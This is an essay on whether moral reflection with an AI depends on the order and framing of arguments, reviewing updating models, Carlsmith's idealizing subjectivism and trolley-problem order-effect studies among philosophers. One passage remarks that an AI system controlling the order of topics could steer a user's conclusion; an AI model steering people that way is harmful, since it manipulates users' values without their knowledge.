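# Does Reflecting on Your Values with an AI Lead to the Same Place by Every Route?

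## What it means for reflection to depend on its path

Reflection is the deliberate reconsideration of one's values or moral judgments in light of questions, cases, arguments and information. People reflect alone, with friends and with teachers, and many now do so with AI systems. Suppose a nurse asks an AI system whether she ought to give a tenth of her income to charity. The system first describes how much good the money could do for strangers, then turns to what she owes her own children, and she concludes that she probably has no such duty. Now suppose the system had presented the same considerations in the same words, but had taken the two topics in the opposite order, and she had concluded that she probably does have this duty.

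The endpoint of reflection is the judgment or ranking of values a person holds when the process stops. Reflection is path dependent when that endpoint depends on the route or on where the person started. The nurse's case is an order effect, a difference in judgment that comes only from the sequence of the material. A framing effect comes only from the wording, as when the assistant describes the same money either as something she gives away or as something she declines to keep. Starting-point dependence is the part of an initial difference between people that remains after the same reflection. If the nurse leaned towards giving, her brother leaned against it, and an identical conversation narrowed the gap between them without closing it, the remaining gap is the starting-point dependence. The last source of path dependence is the interlocutor, the person or AI on the other side of the conversation.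 A different assistant usually picks different questions and words, which changes the order and framing too, so an interlocutor effect is often a combination of order and framing effects.

Path dependence is easy to confuse with a change of mind. A change of mind is a difference between a person's views before and after a single conversation, whereas path dependence is a difference between the endpoints of two conversations that take different routes. If the nurse moves 40 points towards giving regardless of which topic comes first, the conversation has influenced her a great deal, but the order of topics has had no effect. If she stays put on one route and moves ten points on the other, she has hardly changed her mind, but the route has still affected where she ended up.

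Nobody can take both routes fresh, because they will remember the first conversation during the second. Researchers therefore often assign people at random to different routes and compare the group averages, but this can miss effects on individuals. If half the participants always favour the latest argument and the other half always favour the earliest, the averages for the two orders will match even though every participant's conclusion depends on the order.

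### A worked example

A score from 0 to 100 can represent how strongly a person agrees that she ought to give the money away. For one kind of person, each argument moves the score by a fixed amount. The case for giving adds 20, and the case for keeping the money subtracts 10. If she starts at 50, she ends at 60 in either order, passing through 70 if she hears the case for giving first and 40 if she hears it second.

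Another kind of person moves halfway towards the position of each argument she hears. The argument for giving points to 100 and the argument against it points to 0. If she starts at 50 and hears the argument for giving first, she rises to 75 and then falls to 37.5. If she hears it second, she falls to 25 and then rises to 62.5. Changing only the order of two equally strong arguments moves her endpoint by 25 points, to the other side of the middle.

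Take two such people, one starting at 90 and the other at 10, who both hear the argument for giving and then the argument against. The first goes to 95 and then 47.5, and the second goes to 55 and then 27.5. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 20. If they hear the arguments in the other order, they end at 72.5 and 52.5, again 20 points apart. So a person who starts at 10 and hears the argument for giving last ends at 52.5, higher than the 47.5 of a person who starts at 90 and hears it first.

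The general formula shows why the two effects come apart. If a person moves a fraction *a* of the remaining distance at each step, then after two arguments

endpoint = (1 − *a*)² × start + *a*(1 − *a*) × first argument + *a* × second argument.

After both arguments, (1 − *a*)² of the starting difference remains, and each further argument shrinks it. The gap between the two orders is *a*² times the distance between the arguments, and more conversation does not remove it. If the halfway mover keeps hearing the two arguments in alternation, the gap between ending on one and ending on the other grows from 25 points towards 33, while the effect of where she began disappears.

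For a person with fixed weights, the order of the arguments makes no difference, but the effect of the starting point doesn't fade. Two such people who start at 70 and 30 end at 80 and 40, still 40 points apart. A third rule avoids the order effect and also lets starting points fade. Under this rule, a person keeps a running average and counts their first opinion as one item among the rest. Someone who starts at 50 moves to 75 or 25, depending on which argument comes first, then moves only a third of the way towards the second argument and returns to 50 in either case.

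| How the person updates | Endpoint from 50, argument for giving first | Endpoint from 50, argument against first | Share of a starting gap left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds fixed weights (+20, −10) | 60 | 60 | All of it |
| Moves halfway each time | 37.5 | 62.5 | One quarter |
| Keeps a running average | 50 | 50 | One third |

Even under the fixed-weight rule, order can matter when the scale has a limit. On a scale that stops at 100, someone who starts at 90 may face one change that would raise her score by 20 and another that would lower it by 10. She ends at 90 if the rise comes first, because it can only take her to 100, and at 100 if the fall comes first. An order effect near the end of a scale may therefore reflect the scale more than the person.

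### When belief updating ignores order

Probability theory has a precise counterpart to the fixed-weight person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of a claim by a number that expresses how strongly the evidence favours it. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false triples the odds. Multiplying by 3 and then by ½ gives the same result as multiplying by ½ and then by 3, so the order of two independent pieces of evidence does not affect the result. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves this in a general form and contrasts it with how people ordinarily revise their beliefs, which is very sensitive to order. In its example, someone who reads "Alice is sick" and then "Bob visits Alice" may think Bob is a nice guy, but may think less well of him after reading the sentences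 in reverse. That reader need not be making a mistake, because people usually tell events in the order in which they happened, so the order hints at what caused what.

*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) attributes this result to the special circumstance that neither piece of information revises the other or makes it obsolete. Where pieces of information do interfere in this way, it says, one should not expect order independence, "much less demand" it. Moral arguments often interfere like this. The nurse might hear that her sense of owing more to her own children is only a product of evolution. If that argument is any good, it gives her reason to put less weight on that sense. Interference of this kind can make the order matter, but it doesn't have to. A reasoner who remembers everything can still apply the discount whichever comes first, but one who has already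 settled on a view and forgotten the details may not.

*Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2019) answers a question closely related to how far a person can stray from Bayes' rule before order matters. An updating rule is divisible if taking in a body of evidence all at once gives the same result as taking it in piece by piece. Cripps adds three milder requirements: uninformative evidence leaves beliefs unchanged, the labels on the evidence do not matter, and for any given belief, some evidence could lead to it. A rule meets all four conditions exactly when it is equivalent to mapping the person's beliefs one-to-one onto another scale, applying Bayes' rule there, and mapping the result back. Many forms of over- and under-reaction to evidence fit this description.

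Order can matter under one natural-looking habit, which is to move only part of the way from one's old belief to the belief that Bayes' rule yields. Suppose a cautious person moves half of the way, starts at 50 per cent, and meets two equally strong and opposed pieces of evidence, one tripling the odds and the other cutting them to a third. Bayes' rule would bring her back to exactly 50 per cent. She ends at about 49.1 per cent if the opposing evidence comes last and 50.9 per cent if the supporting evidence does. She resembles the halfway mover of the worked example, but her order effect is under two points instead of 25. A rule can violate order independence while barely changing anyone's conclusions in practice, so the size of an effect matters as much as its existence.

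Cripps also argues for order independence on the grounds that any present belief could itself be the product of earlier evidence. If it matters whether a person stopped to form that belief before hearing the rest, the belief has gained a special role merely because she started from it. This is a good argument, but order independence does not show that someone reasons well. As Cripps notes, a complete dogmatist, who never changes a belief whatever the evidence, is order independent too. So if a study of reflection with an AI finds no order effect, the participants may have weighed everything they heard fairly, or they may have ignored it.

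Philosophers disagree about whether order dependence is a defect in Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. If a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight leaves an observer 70 per cent confident that it is green, and a second glimpse leaves the observer 40 per cent confident, the final figure is 40. In the reverse order, it is 70. *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell, 2019) revisits a well-known defence of the rule by Marc Lange, who argued in 2000 that reversing the figures does not reverse the experiences behind them. A glimpse that lowers confidence from 70 to 40 per cent must provide stronger evidence against green than one that lowers it from 50 to 40.

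The same defence applies to the halfway mover. The argument against giving moves her down 37.5 points when she hears it second and only 25 when she hears it first, so perhaps she has had two different experiences of one text. She may therefore not be irrational, but this does little to settle the worry about AI systems, because an assistant controls the text and its order and could still use them to steer her by 25 points.

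Evidence about real people suggests that order effects are common enough to matter but far from universal. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested Hogarth and Einhorn's model, in which people adjust an opinion step by step. When the evidence conflicted, participants gave more weight to whatever came last, especially when the conflicting items were further apart. The formula for the halfway mover has the same property. Participants still favored the later evidence after training meant to help them understand the task.

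*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) found that order affected some people much more than others. Participants guessed which of two states was the true one from four signals that arrived one at a time, each correct with a known probability (60 or 80 per cent in the main versions), and reported their confidence after every signal. Order made almost no difference for most participants, but a quarter to a third overreacted when the latest signal contradicted the earlier ones. Their confidence was between 25.3 and 56.9 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last.

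Sarnoff then tested the assumption that a person's current belief sums up everything relevant she has heard so far. The test compared how people updated from a belief they had reached themselves with how they updated from the same number when the experimenter supplied it. The assumption failed across the sample. Among those who showed no order effect, beliefs built up through a sequence were more extreme, by as much as 15 points in some conditions. Unlike the people in the worked example, most of Sarnoff's participants evidently responded to more than their current belief. Two users who are both at 70 on some moral question may therefore react differently to the same next argument if one reasoned her way there and the other took the figure from somebody else. However, Sarnoff's questions had correct answers and known odds, which moral questions lack, so the percentages should not be carried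 over.

### Short-run and long-run path dependence

Social scientists met similar problems in explaining why technologies and institutions seem to depend on their histories. Scott Page, who works on complex systems at the University of Michigan, complained that "path dependence" had become "a trendy way to say that history matters". *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) separates processes in which the order of past events matters from those in which only the collection of events matters, which Page calls "phat"-dependent, using an anagram of "path". For example, when jurors announce their opinions in turn, the process is phat-dependent if each juror considers only how many others have said guilty or innocent, and path-dependent if it also matters to them who spoke first. In these terms, the fixed-weight person is phat-dependent, while the halfway mover is path-dependent and gives most weight to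 the recent past.

Page also draws a distinction that matters more for reflection. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on the past, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern does. Page illustrates this with an urn holding one maroon and one brown ball. If each draw adds another ball of the colour just drawn, the mix can settle at any proportion, depending on early luck. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw still depends on the past, but the mix always approaches half and half. An experiment that finds two groups of people differ after one conversation has therefore found outcome dependence, but has not shown that they would still differ after a hundred conversations.

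A standard theorem, which Page thinks historians neglect, gives sufficient conditions for a process's history to stop mattering in the long run. If the process has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, then it has the same long-run distribution wherever it began. Reflection could break these conditions in ordinary ways. A person might adopt a view and stop reading its critics, which closes off some states, or she might come to trust a different sort of argument, which changes the rules.

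Even when the starting point stops mattering, people may still not agree. If the halfway mover keeps hearing arguments for and against at random, then in the long run she is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, wherever she started. Two such people can be far apart on any given day, even though their positions have the same long-run distribution. Convergence in the stricter sense means that different routes lead to the same endpoint, within measurement noise.

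### Why the answer matters

Path dependence matters partly for a practical reason: a person who learns that her view of her duties depended on which topic came up first may reasonably hold it with less confidence. But its importance is much more fundamental on one family of theories about value, according to which reflection determines what is valuable as well as helping people discover it.

Idealizing subjectivism, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it, is the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some ideal process of gaining information and reflecting. The attitudes she would have at the end of that process are her idealised values. The view appeals to people who doubt that value is a brute feature of the world but still think we can be mistaken about it. One of Carlsmith's examples is a man inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand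 piano, who knows that the same sum, given to a malaria charity, would save several lives in expectation. If he would choose to donate once he vividly imagined those lives, then his present inclination is in some sense an error by his own lights.

Carlsmith had treated something like this view as a best guess, but in a 2021 essay he explained why it may not give a determinate answer. Suppose the ideal process includes learning every relevant fact, reading every relevant book and having every relevant experience. A person must still go through them in some order, and one order might leave her with very different values from another. Ordinary life often works this way. Somebody meets a new partner who loves the Stoics, moves to another state, reads Seneca and falls in with libertarians, and ends up with commitments that another chance meeting would not have produced. Carlsmith sees no guarantee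 that a more ideal process would remove this contingency.

An idealizing subjectivist cannot say, as one could in other fields, that the best order is the one that leads to the truth, because on that view there is no truth about value independent of what the process produces. Carlsmith also considers using the person's own preferences to pick the right process, but finds that the same problem recurs, because the procedure she would choose for working out her values might itself depend on the weather, what she had for breakfast, or which books she had read and in what order.

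Carlsmith considers two responses. The first is to hope that, leaving aside obvious missteps, people arrive in much the same place however they learn and reflect. This hope is partly empirical, but experiments on short conversations provide only weak evidence about it, because an hour with a chatbot falls far short of full information. The second is to tolerate the indeterminacy. Many useful concepts have blurred edges (some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes), and a person's many possible idealised selves may agree on a good deal even if they disagree on the rest. Carlsmith doubts that many of them would devote their lives to eating as many bricks as possible. If none of them favours cruelty to cats, then cruelty to cats is a mistake for that person.

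*Whose expected value?*, an essay on how effective altruists reason about the consequences of their actions, proposes that people's expectations should match their best guess about what an ideal version of themselves would expect. It cites Carlsmith for the view that probably no single process of reflection is privileged, and notes that if the ideal is indeterminate, people's own expectations may have to become more indeterminate too. Someone who defers to an ideal self with no settled opinion may find it hard to say which of two actions is better.

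A reader replying to Carlsmith pointed out that betting on convergence is safe only for people whose values are still unformed. The argument for the bet is that if the routes converge, a person gains by reflecting further and deferring to the result, and if they don't, she loses nothing because all the endpoints are on the same footing. But someone with firm convictions might give up a cause she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the somewhat arbitrary product of one procedure among many. Carlsmith's own conclusion goes further. He holds that a person may treat her possible idealised selves as advisers, but could reject their verdict even if they all agreed.

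### Three readings of divergence

Suppose the nurse would end at 37.5 by one route and 62.5 by the other. The gap might be an error. She may have half forgotten the first topic by the end of each conversation, so that at least one answer doesn't reflect what she had heard. If so, showing her both transcripts side by side should close most of the gap, and she would probably reject the earlier answer. An assistant could help by returning to the first topic before she decides.

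The gap might also be noise. People give somewhat different answers to the same question on different days. If her answers would range from 30 to 70 when an identical conversation was repeated, a 25-point difference between two single conversations is little evidence that order matters. Testing for an order effect therefore requires repeating each route to see whether the difference between routes exceeds the variation within each one.

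Or both endpoints might be acceptable. The nurse might compare the two lines of reasoning, find no forgotten premise in either, and recognise each as a coherent way of fitting her principles to her judgments about cases (philosophers call such a fit reflective equilibrium). Her approval would be weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith observes, a process that changes someone's values can easily lead that person to endorse the process. But if she would approve of both from either endpoint, and also from the views she held before either conversation, it would be hard to say what mistake she had made. Better memory and more repetition would not bring the two answers together, and whoever chose the order of the topics would have determined which of the acceptable conclusions she reached.

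## Philosophers given moral dilemmas in different orders

Professional moral philosophers should be the people most likely to reach the same moral conclusion by different routes, since they know the standard dilemmas and spend much of their working lives fitting principles to cases. In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers found that ordinary people's verdicts on thought experiments varied with the order of the cases and other factors that ought not to matter. This raised the question of whether professional philosophers do any better. The most popular response, the expertise defence, was that philosophers are experts in their field, as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs, so the failings of untrained people are no guide to them. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) point out in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that researchers had tested hardly any philosophers until the early 2010s,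 so nobody knew whether the defence was true.

### The 2012 study

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared how philosophers with graduate degrees, academics in other fields, and people outside academia judged pairs of cases presented in varying order. The best-known pair comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which kills him. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table gives the share of each group who rated the two actions the same.

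| Group | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics | 50% | 75% |

The ethicists shifted most, but the differences between the groups were so small that they could easily have arisen by chance. The other two pairs gave similar results overall. One, about moral luck, compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl. The other compared snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one.

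If the two groups of philosophers were otherwise alike, a 19-point gap means that at least 19 per cent of them would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The share could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. But Schwitzgebel has acknowledged that order may have had no effect on most of the philosophers.

### From cases to principles

At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why flipping the switch might be acceptable when pushing the man is not. The man's body stops the boxcar, whereas the death on the side track does nothing to save the five.

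Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who saw the footbridge case first. The gap grew to 70 per cent against 28 when the order of the moral-luck cases pushed in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases. Even among ethics PhDs, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. All participants had read every case by the time they were asked about the doctrine, so the groups differed only in the order they read them.

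An order effect is more serious when it changes a principle than when it changes the judgment of a single case. Someone who judges the switch case harshly because of what came before it may still judge the next case on its merits. But if she adopts a principle to make sense of that harsh judgment, the order in which she saw the cases can also affect her views on cases she has not yet seen.

Schwitzgebel concluded that the philosophers were better at finding principles to justify verdicts they had already reached than at applying principles consistently. One reader objected that some moral theorists think we should work from cases to principles, and that the search for reflective equilibrium also allows this. Schwitzgebel answered that a principle found this way may well be true. But if its appeal depends on an influence the philosophers would disown, a settled commitment to the principle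 probably doesn't drive their judgments.

The evidence on principles is less consistent than these figures suggest. In the first study, order affected philosophers' views on double effect and on moral luck, but not on the difference between acts and omissions, and non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. The double-effect result did not replicate in Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, where 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. Non-philosophers' answers also shifted slightly in this unexpected direction, which the researchers could not explain. Only 66 philosophers both took a version close to the original and were unfamiliar with such research, which was too few to tell whether the earlier effect was real.

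The second study did find that context affected another principle, about whether it matters that harm is done in person. Instead of the footbridge case, some participants read a trapdoor case, in which pulling a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path. Of the philosophers who read the trapdoor case, 32 per cent later said that harming someone in person was morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who read the footbridge case. Philosophers' views on this principle therefore depended on which cases they had read, even though the order of the cases had no detectable effect on principles.

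### A second study with more time to think

The philosopher Regina Rini had found the first study's result odd, because philosophers who already knew the trolley problem should have remembered their old answers, which the order of a questionnaire cannot change. The ethicist Peter Singer, for example, would not need to work out whether it is consistent to rescue a drowning child but ignore distant poverty, because he has been answering that question for more than forty years. Rini suggested that perhaps many of the philosophers had never formed a firm view, or knew that their views fluctuated. If they knew this, they would presumably avoid building theories on those views.

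Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the second study partly to address this. They recruited 497 philosophers and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects, mainly by writing to American university departments they had not approached before. They asked the philosophers whether they knew the problems, had expertise in them, and had held a stable opinion about them before taking part.

They also told a random half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction and imagining variants of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could answer. The instructions had some effect, as the median response time for the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds.

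The order effect was as strong as before. Across all participants, 24 per cent rated the switch and footbridge cases the same if the switch came first, against 45 per cent if it came second. For the switch and trapdoor cases, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. People in the reflection group were less likely to rate the paired cases the same (39 per cent against 54), so reflection changed their answers. But neither reflection nor being a philosopher detectably reduced the order effect, although the sample was large enough to reveal even fairly small differences.

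About 77 per cent of the philosophers knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion on them, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. None of these groups had a smaller order effect than the other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the cases the same when they saw the switch case first, and 56 per cent did when they saw it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The difference between those two increases fell just short of statistical significance, so it is not good evidence that order affects specialists more. Rini was unconvinced by the question about stability, because people may be reluctant to call their own professional opinions unstable.

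The study also tested a framing effect with the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second wording describes the same programmes by how many people will die. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and only 32 per cent did when it was about lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. The 47-point difference among philosophers was about twice the effect that the order of the trolley cases had on participants.

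Participants then faced a similar choice with the opposite wording, about either a nuclear meltdown or the disease, whichever they had not yet seen. Their second answers moved towards those typical of the first wording, as though anchored by the first problem. This result counts against one argument that the framing effect is reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe option more attractive. If so, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman note, the same words should have had the same effect when they came second. Experts, who presumably knew the numbers were exact, should also have been less susceptible.

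Ninety-eight seconds is long enough for a second thought, but hardly for the kind of reflection that might lead someone to give up a long-held view, so this was a mild test of reflection. The result shows that telling people to consider other descriptions has little effect in that time, even when they know what sort of trick to expect.

### Why the footbridge case has more pull

Order changes judgments of the switch case far more than judgments of the footbridge case. On the second study's scale, where higher numbers mean morally worse, the average rating for flipping the switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the average for pushing the man fell from 5.5 to 5.2. The switch ratings shifted by 0.62 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the footbridge ratings by 0.18.

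Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, had argued for a stricter pattern, in which only actions that people normally accept are open to order effects, and only straight after an action that they reject. The small shift in the footbridge case suggests that this claim is slightly too strong. The drop in approval of the switch is well established, however. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several studies that found it, and Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found it again among 162 people recruited online. In their experiment, judgments of the switch case shifted by 0.60 standard deviations, and judgments of the footbridge case did not shift reliably.

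Schwitzgebel and Cushman explain the order effect partly by a desire for consistency. People who have just condemned pushing see that flipping the switch is similar and condemn that too. Those who start by approving of flipping the switch also see the similarity, but they are so sure that pushing is wrong that they would rather treat the cases differently.

A second explanation, based on the psychologist Joshua Greene's work, is that imagining the push causes an emotional aversion that lingers and influences how people judge the next case. Calmly calculating about the switch first does not prevent that aversion when the push comes second.

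Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann instead proposed a causal explanation. In the footbridge case, a single chain runs from the push through the man's death to the rescue of the five. In the switch case, the chain splits, with one branch leading to the rescue and the other to the death. Reading about the push first draws attention to the link between acting and killing. People can also find that link in the switch case, so the switch looks worse. Reading about the switch first draws attention to a direct link between acting and saving. The footbridge case has no such link, because the death comes in between, so the push looks no better.

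Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the two theories with a case in which someone shoves five people off the track to safety, and the train then kills another person further along. If leftover emotion caused the order effect, judgments about this case and the ordinary push should affect each other. The causal theory predicts that they won't, and the study found that they didn't.

The trapdoor case supports the same conclusion, since it produces an order effect without physical contact. Mihailov and colleagues treat this as evidence against the emotional explanation. In their data, neither the switch rating nor the trapdoor rating shifted reliably on its own, so the larger 2015 study is better evidence. But dropping someone to their death by remote control is still unpleasant to imagine, so the result rules out physical contact as the sole cause more clearly than it rules out emotion.

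They also ran an experiment without victims, in which 311 people considered whether to break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup at a toy truck. People judged diverting the train 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable when they considered the throwing case first, and throwing the cup 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable when they considered the train case first. When another 333 people judged whether each action broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order had no significant effect.

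Neither theory predicted a shift in both directions, and the researchers call the result a puzzle and say others should try to replicate it. They suggest that the first case might act as an anchor. The lopsided trolley result would then be a special case, because people oppose pushing someone to his death too firmly for an anchor to change their judgment. If so, the order of topics in a conversation should matter most for questions on which the person has no firm view, which are often the ones people most want to think through.

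### Learning or bias?

Someone who thinks worse of flipping the switch after reading the footbridge case may have learned something from it, perhaps by noticing that the person on the side track would have been safe if nobody had intervened.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, base an objection on this possibility. They distinguish updating effects, which appear in judgments people give along the way, from genuine order effects, which remain after people have seen everything. Even a perfect Bayesian would show updating effects, though their final opinion would not depend on the order of independent evidence.

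Horne and Livengood argue that critics of moral intuition have plenty of evidence for updating effects, but that an updating effect alone is no reason to distrust a judgment, since the earlier case may be relevant to the later one. Genuine order effects look more suspicious, but the evidence for them is weaker. A rule against trusting any faculty that shows order effects would also rule out trusting memory, perception and testimony.

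Most of the trolley results are updating effects in this sense. Participants rated the first case before reading the second, so comparing the two ratings compares a less informed answer with a better informed one. There is also some evidence that people learn from cases. Horne and Livengood describe an experiment in which one transplant dilemma, hidden among many others, changed how strongly people agreed with a moral belief they had rated earlier. The experimenters took precautions to keep participants from simply remembering and adjusting their first rating.

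Schwitzgebel replied in 2015, when the paper first appeared online. He argued that trained philosophers are unlikely to learn anything about the trolley problem from a few minutes with a questionnaire. He also argued that the shift on the question about double effect is a genuine order effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition, because participants answered that question after reading every case. He agreed that it would be silly to reject every source of knowledge that shows order effects, but said that the size and frequency of the effects matter. The moral dilemmas he and Cushman had tried, he said, typically produced shifts of about 10 to 20 percentage points.

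The first reply works well for philosophers, but not for people meeting such cases for the first time, because they have more to learn. The second relies on a result that the 2015 study failed to reproduce. So there is strong evidence that order changes what philosophers say about the switch case immediately after the footbridge case, but much weaker evidence that it changes the views they finally settle on.

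A better experiment would collect ratings only after people had read both cases. Half would read the footbridge case first and half the switch case first. Everyone would then rate both with the texts side by side, answering the two questions in random order. If the usual effect comes from learning, the groups should agree, because both will have learned from the same two cases. If they still disagree, the reading order itself has affected their ratings. A follow-up a week later would help show whether the order had taught them something or only changed their mood, since the effect of learning should last longer.

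One of Schwitzgebel's readers proposed that the researchers tell some participants about the order effect and let them revise their answers. Schwitzgebel thought this would plausibly shrink the effect, but might instead enlarge it by making people more eager to be consistent.

Horne and Livengood also doubted that an effect that fades after the experiment could matter to philosophy. Schwitzgebel agreed that it probably fades, but worried that philosophers might lean one way on one occasion and the other way on the next.

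Order might also have a longer-lasting effect on a whole field. The philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that philosophers may accept turning the trolley in certain complicated variants only because they first met those variants alongside the switch case. Otsuka once showed students the footbridge case and then a looping variant, before they had seen the switch case. Most of those who voted rejected killing the one person in both cases. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order of a paper's cases and its author's conclusions.

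### Later studies and everyday moral questions

Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether wording, rather than order, affects expert judgments. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, always in the same order, and varied how each was framed. In one, a man can save five swimmers by making loud noises that divert a shark, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants judged whether he should make the noises, and the question mentioned either the swimmers he would save or the fisherman he would kill.

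Across all five scenarios combined, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but not significantly so. When the scenarios were tested one at a time, framing significantly affected philosophers only in a version of the "Asian disease" problem, but affected laypeople in both that problem and the shark scenario. This difference was the best sign yet of an advantage for experts, although Wiegmann conceded that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for testing several scenarios. Neither group showed the difference between judging one's own actions and judging other people's that earlier researchers had reported in philosophers.

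Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that the expertise defence might still hold case by case, where there is evidence that philosophers resist a particular influence in particular circumstances. Nobody could work out which influences those are without empirical research. Horvath adds that the problem remains for those who think intuitions merely reveal our own commitments, because a biased answer can hide those commitments from the person who holds them.

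Research on training gives little more support to the idea of a general skill. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* reports that studying philosophy changed people's judgments only in specific areas, and not consistently even there. Experts in other fields are not clearly better protected against framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger that found no significant difference in these effects between types of participant, and a later study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than college students.

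Some order effects outside ethics have replicated poorly. An influential 2008 study described a man who, after a blow to the head, could judge the temperature with perfect but unexplained accuracy. It reported that people's willingness to say he "knows" the temperature depended on which case they had read before. When another team repeated the experiment with 1,626 participants, average answers in the three conditions differed by less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. But Mihailov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of findings in experimental philosophy as a whole replicate, and the trolley effect is among the more reliable ones.

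Order effects are much harder to estimate for ordinary moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or how much to give to charity. The figure of about 0.6 standard deviations applies to judgments about one action, flipping the switch, made straight after reading about one unusually repellent alternative. Judgments about the footbridge case itself move by 0.2 or less. Both cases are also short, and participants read them back to back. Horne and Livengood cite a meta-analysis by Hogarth and Einhorn suggesting that longer material weakens order effects, so a leisurely discussion of a real decision might produce smaller ones.

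Irrelevant influences can affect everyday judgments, however. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such influences, describes a 2005 experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt in which incidental disgust led some people to condemn a man named Dan who had done nothing wrong. One of them explained that "it just seems like he's up to something", much as Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers find principles for verdicts they have already reached.

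Rehren (2020) compares trolley-style dilemmas with ordinary morality more directly, although it concerns stability over time rather than order. Participants judged sacrificial dilemmas and answered two general questionnaires about morality, then did both again later. Their answers to the dilemmas and the questionnaires were about equally stable on three measures, so strange cases may not be especially prone to unstable answers. Rehren could not easily explain the changes in participants' answers as changes of mind based on reasons.

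## Computer models of people reconciling principles with cases

The philosophers in the 2012 study endorsed principles that suited the verdicts they had just given. Many moral philosophers recommend doing this, but also revising one's verdicts to suit one's principles, or to "bite the bullet", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* puts it. Going back and forth between the two is the standard procedure for reaching reflective equilibrium.

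Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 for rules of logic. We justify a rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it agrees with the rules. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular", but thought the circle virtuous because rules and inferences support each other once they agree. John Rawls named the procedure reflective equilibrium and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people to start from considered judgments, leaving out any they had made while frightened, upset or hesitant, or when they stood to gain. Rawls asked whether everyone would then reach the same equilibrium but declined to speculate, as Freivogel (2023) notes in *Virtuously Circular*, a thesis on the method.

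The procedure does not guarantee a single result, even for one person. Suppose the nurse believes that her money would save a life, that she must give it if it would, and that she need not give it. She can restore consistency by dropping any one of these beliefs, and consistency alone gives her no reason to drop one rather than another. Two people who share all three beliefs can therefore end up disagreeing, and two people who start from different beliefs can disagree in even more ways. Critics including Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that this makes the method too weak to justify anyone's views. The dispute was hard to settle while descriptions of the method were vague. A computer model makes it easier to settle because the modeller has to specify every step.

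### Taking cases one at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated reasoners who meet cases one by one, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new counterexample. Each case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. For a duty to help someone, the features might be whether the danger is grave, whether helping is cheap, and whether the person is nearby. A child drowning in a nearby pond would be YYY, and a child overseas who needs an expensive operation to survive would be YNN. The simulations used five features, which gives 32 possible cases.

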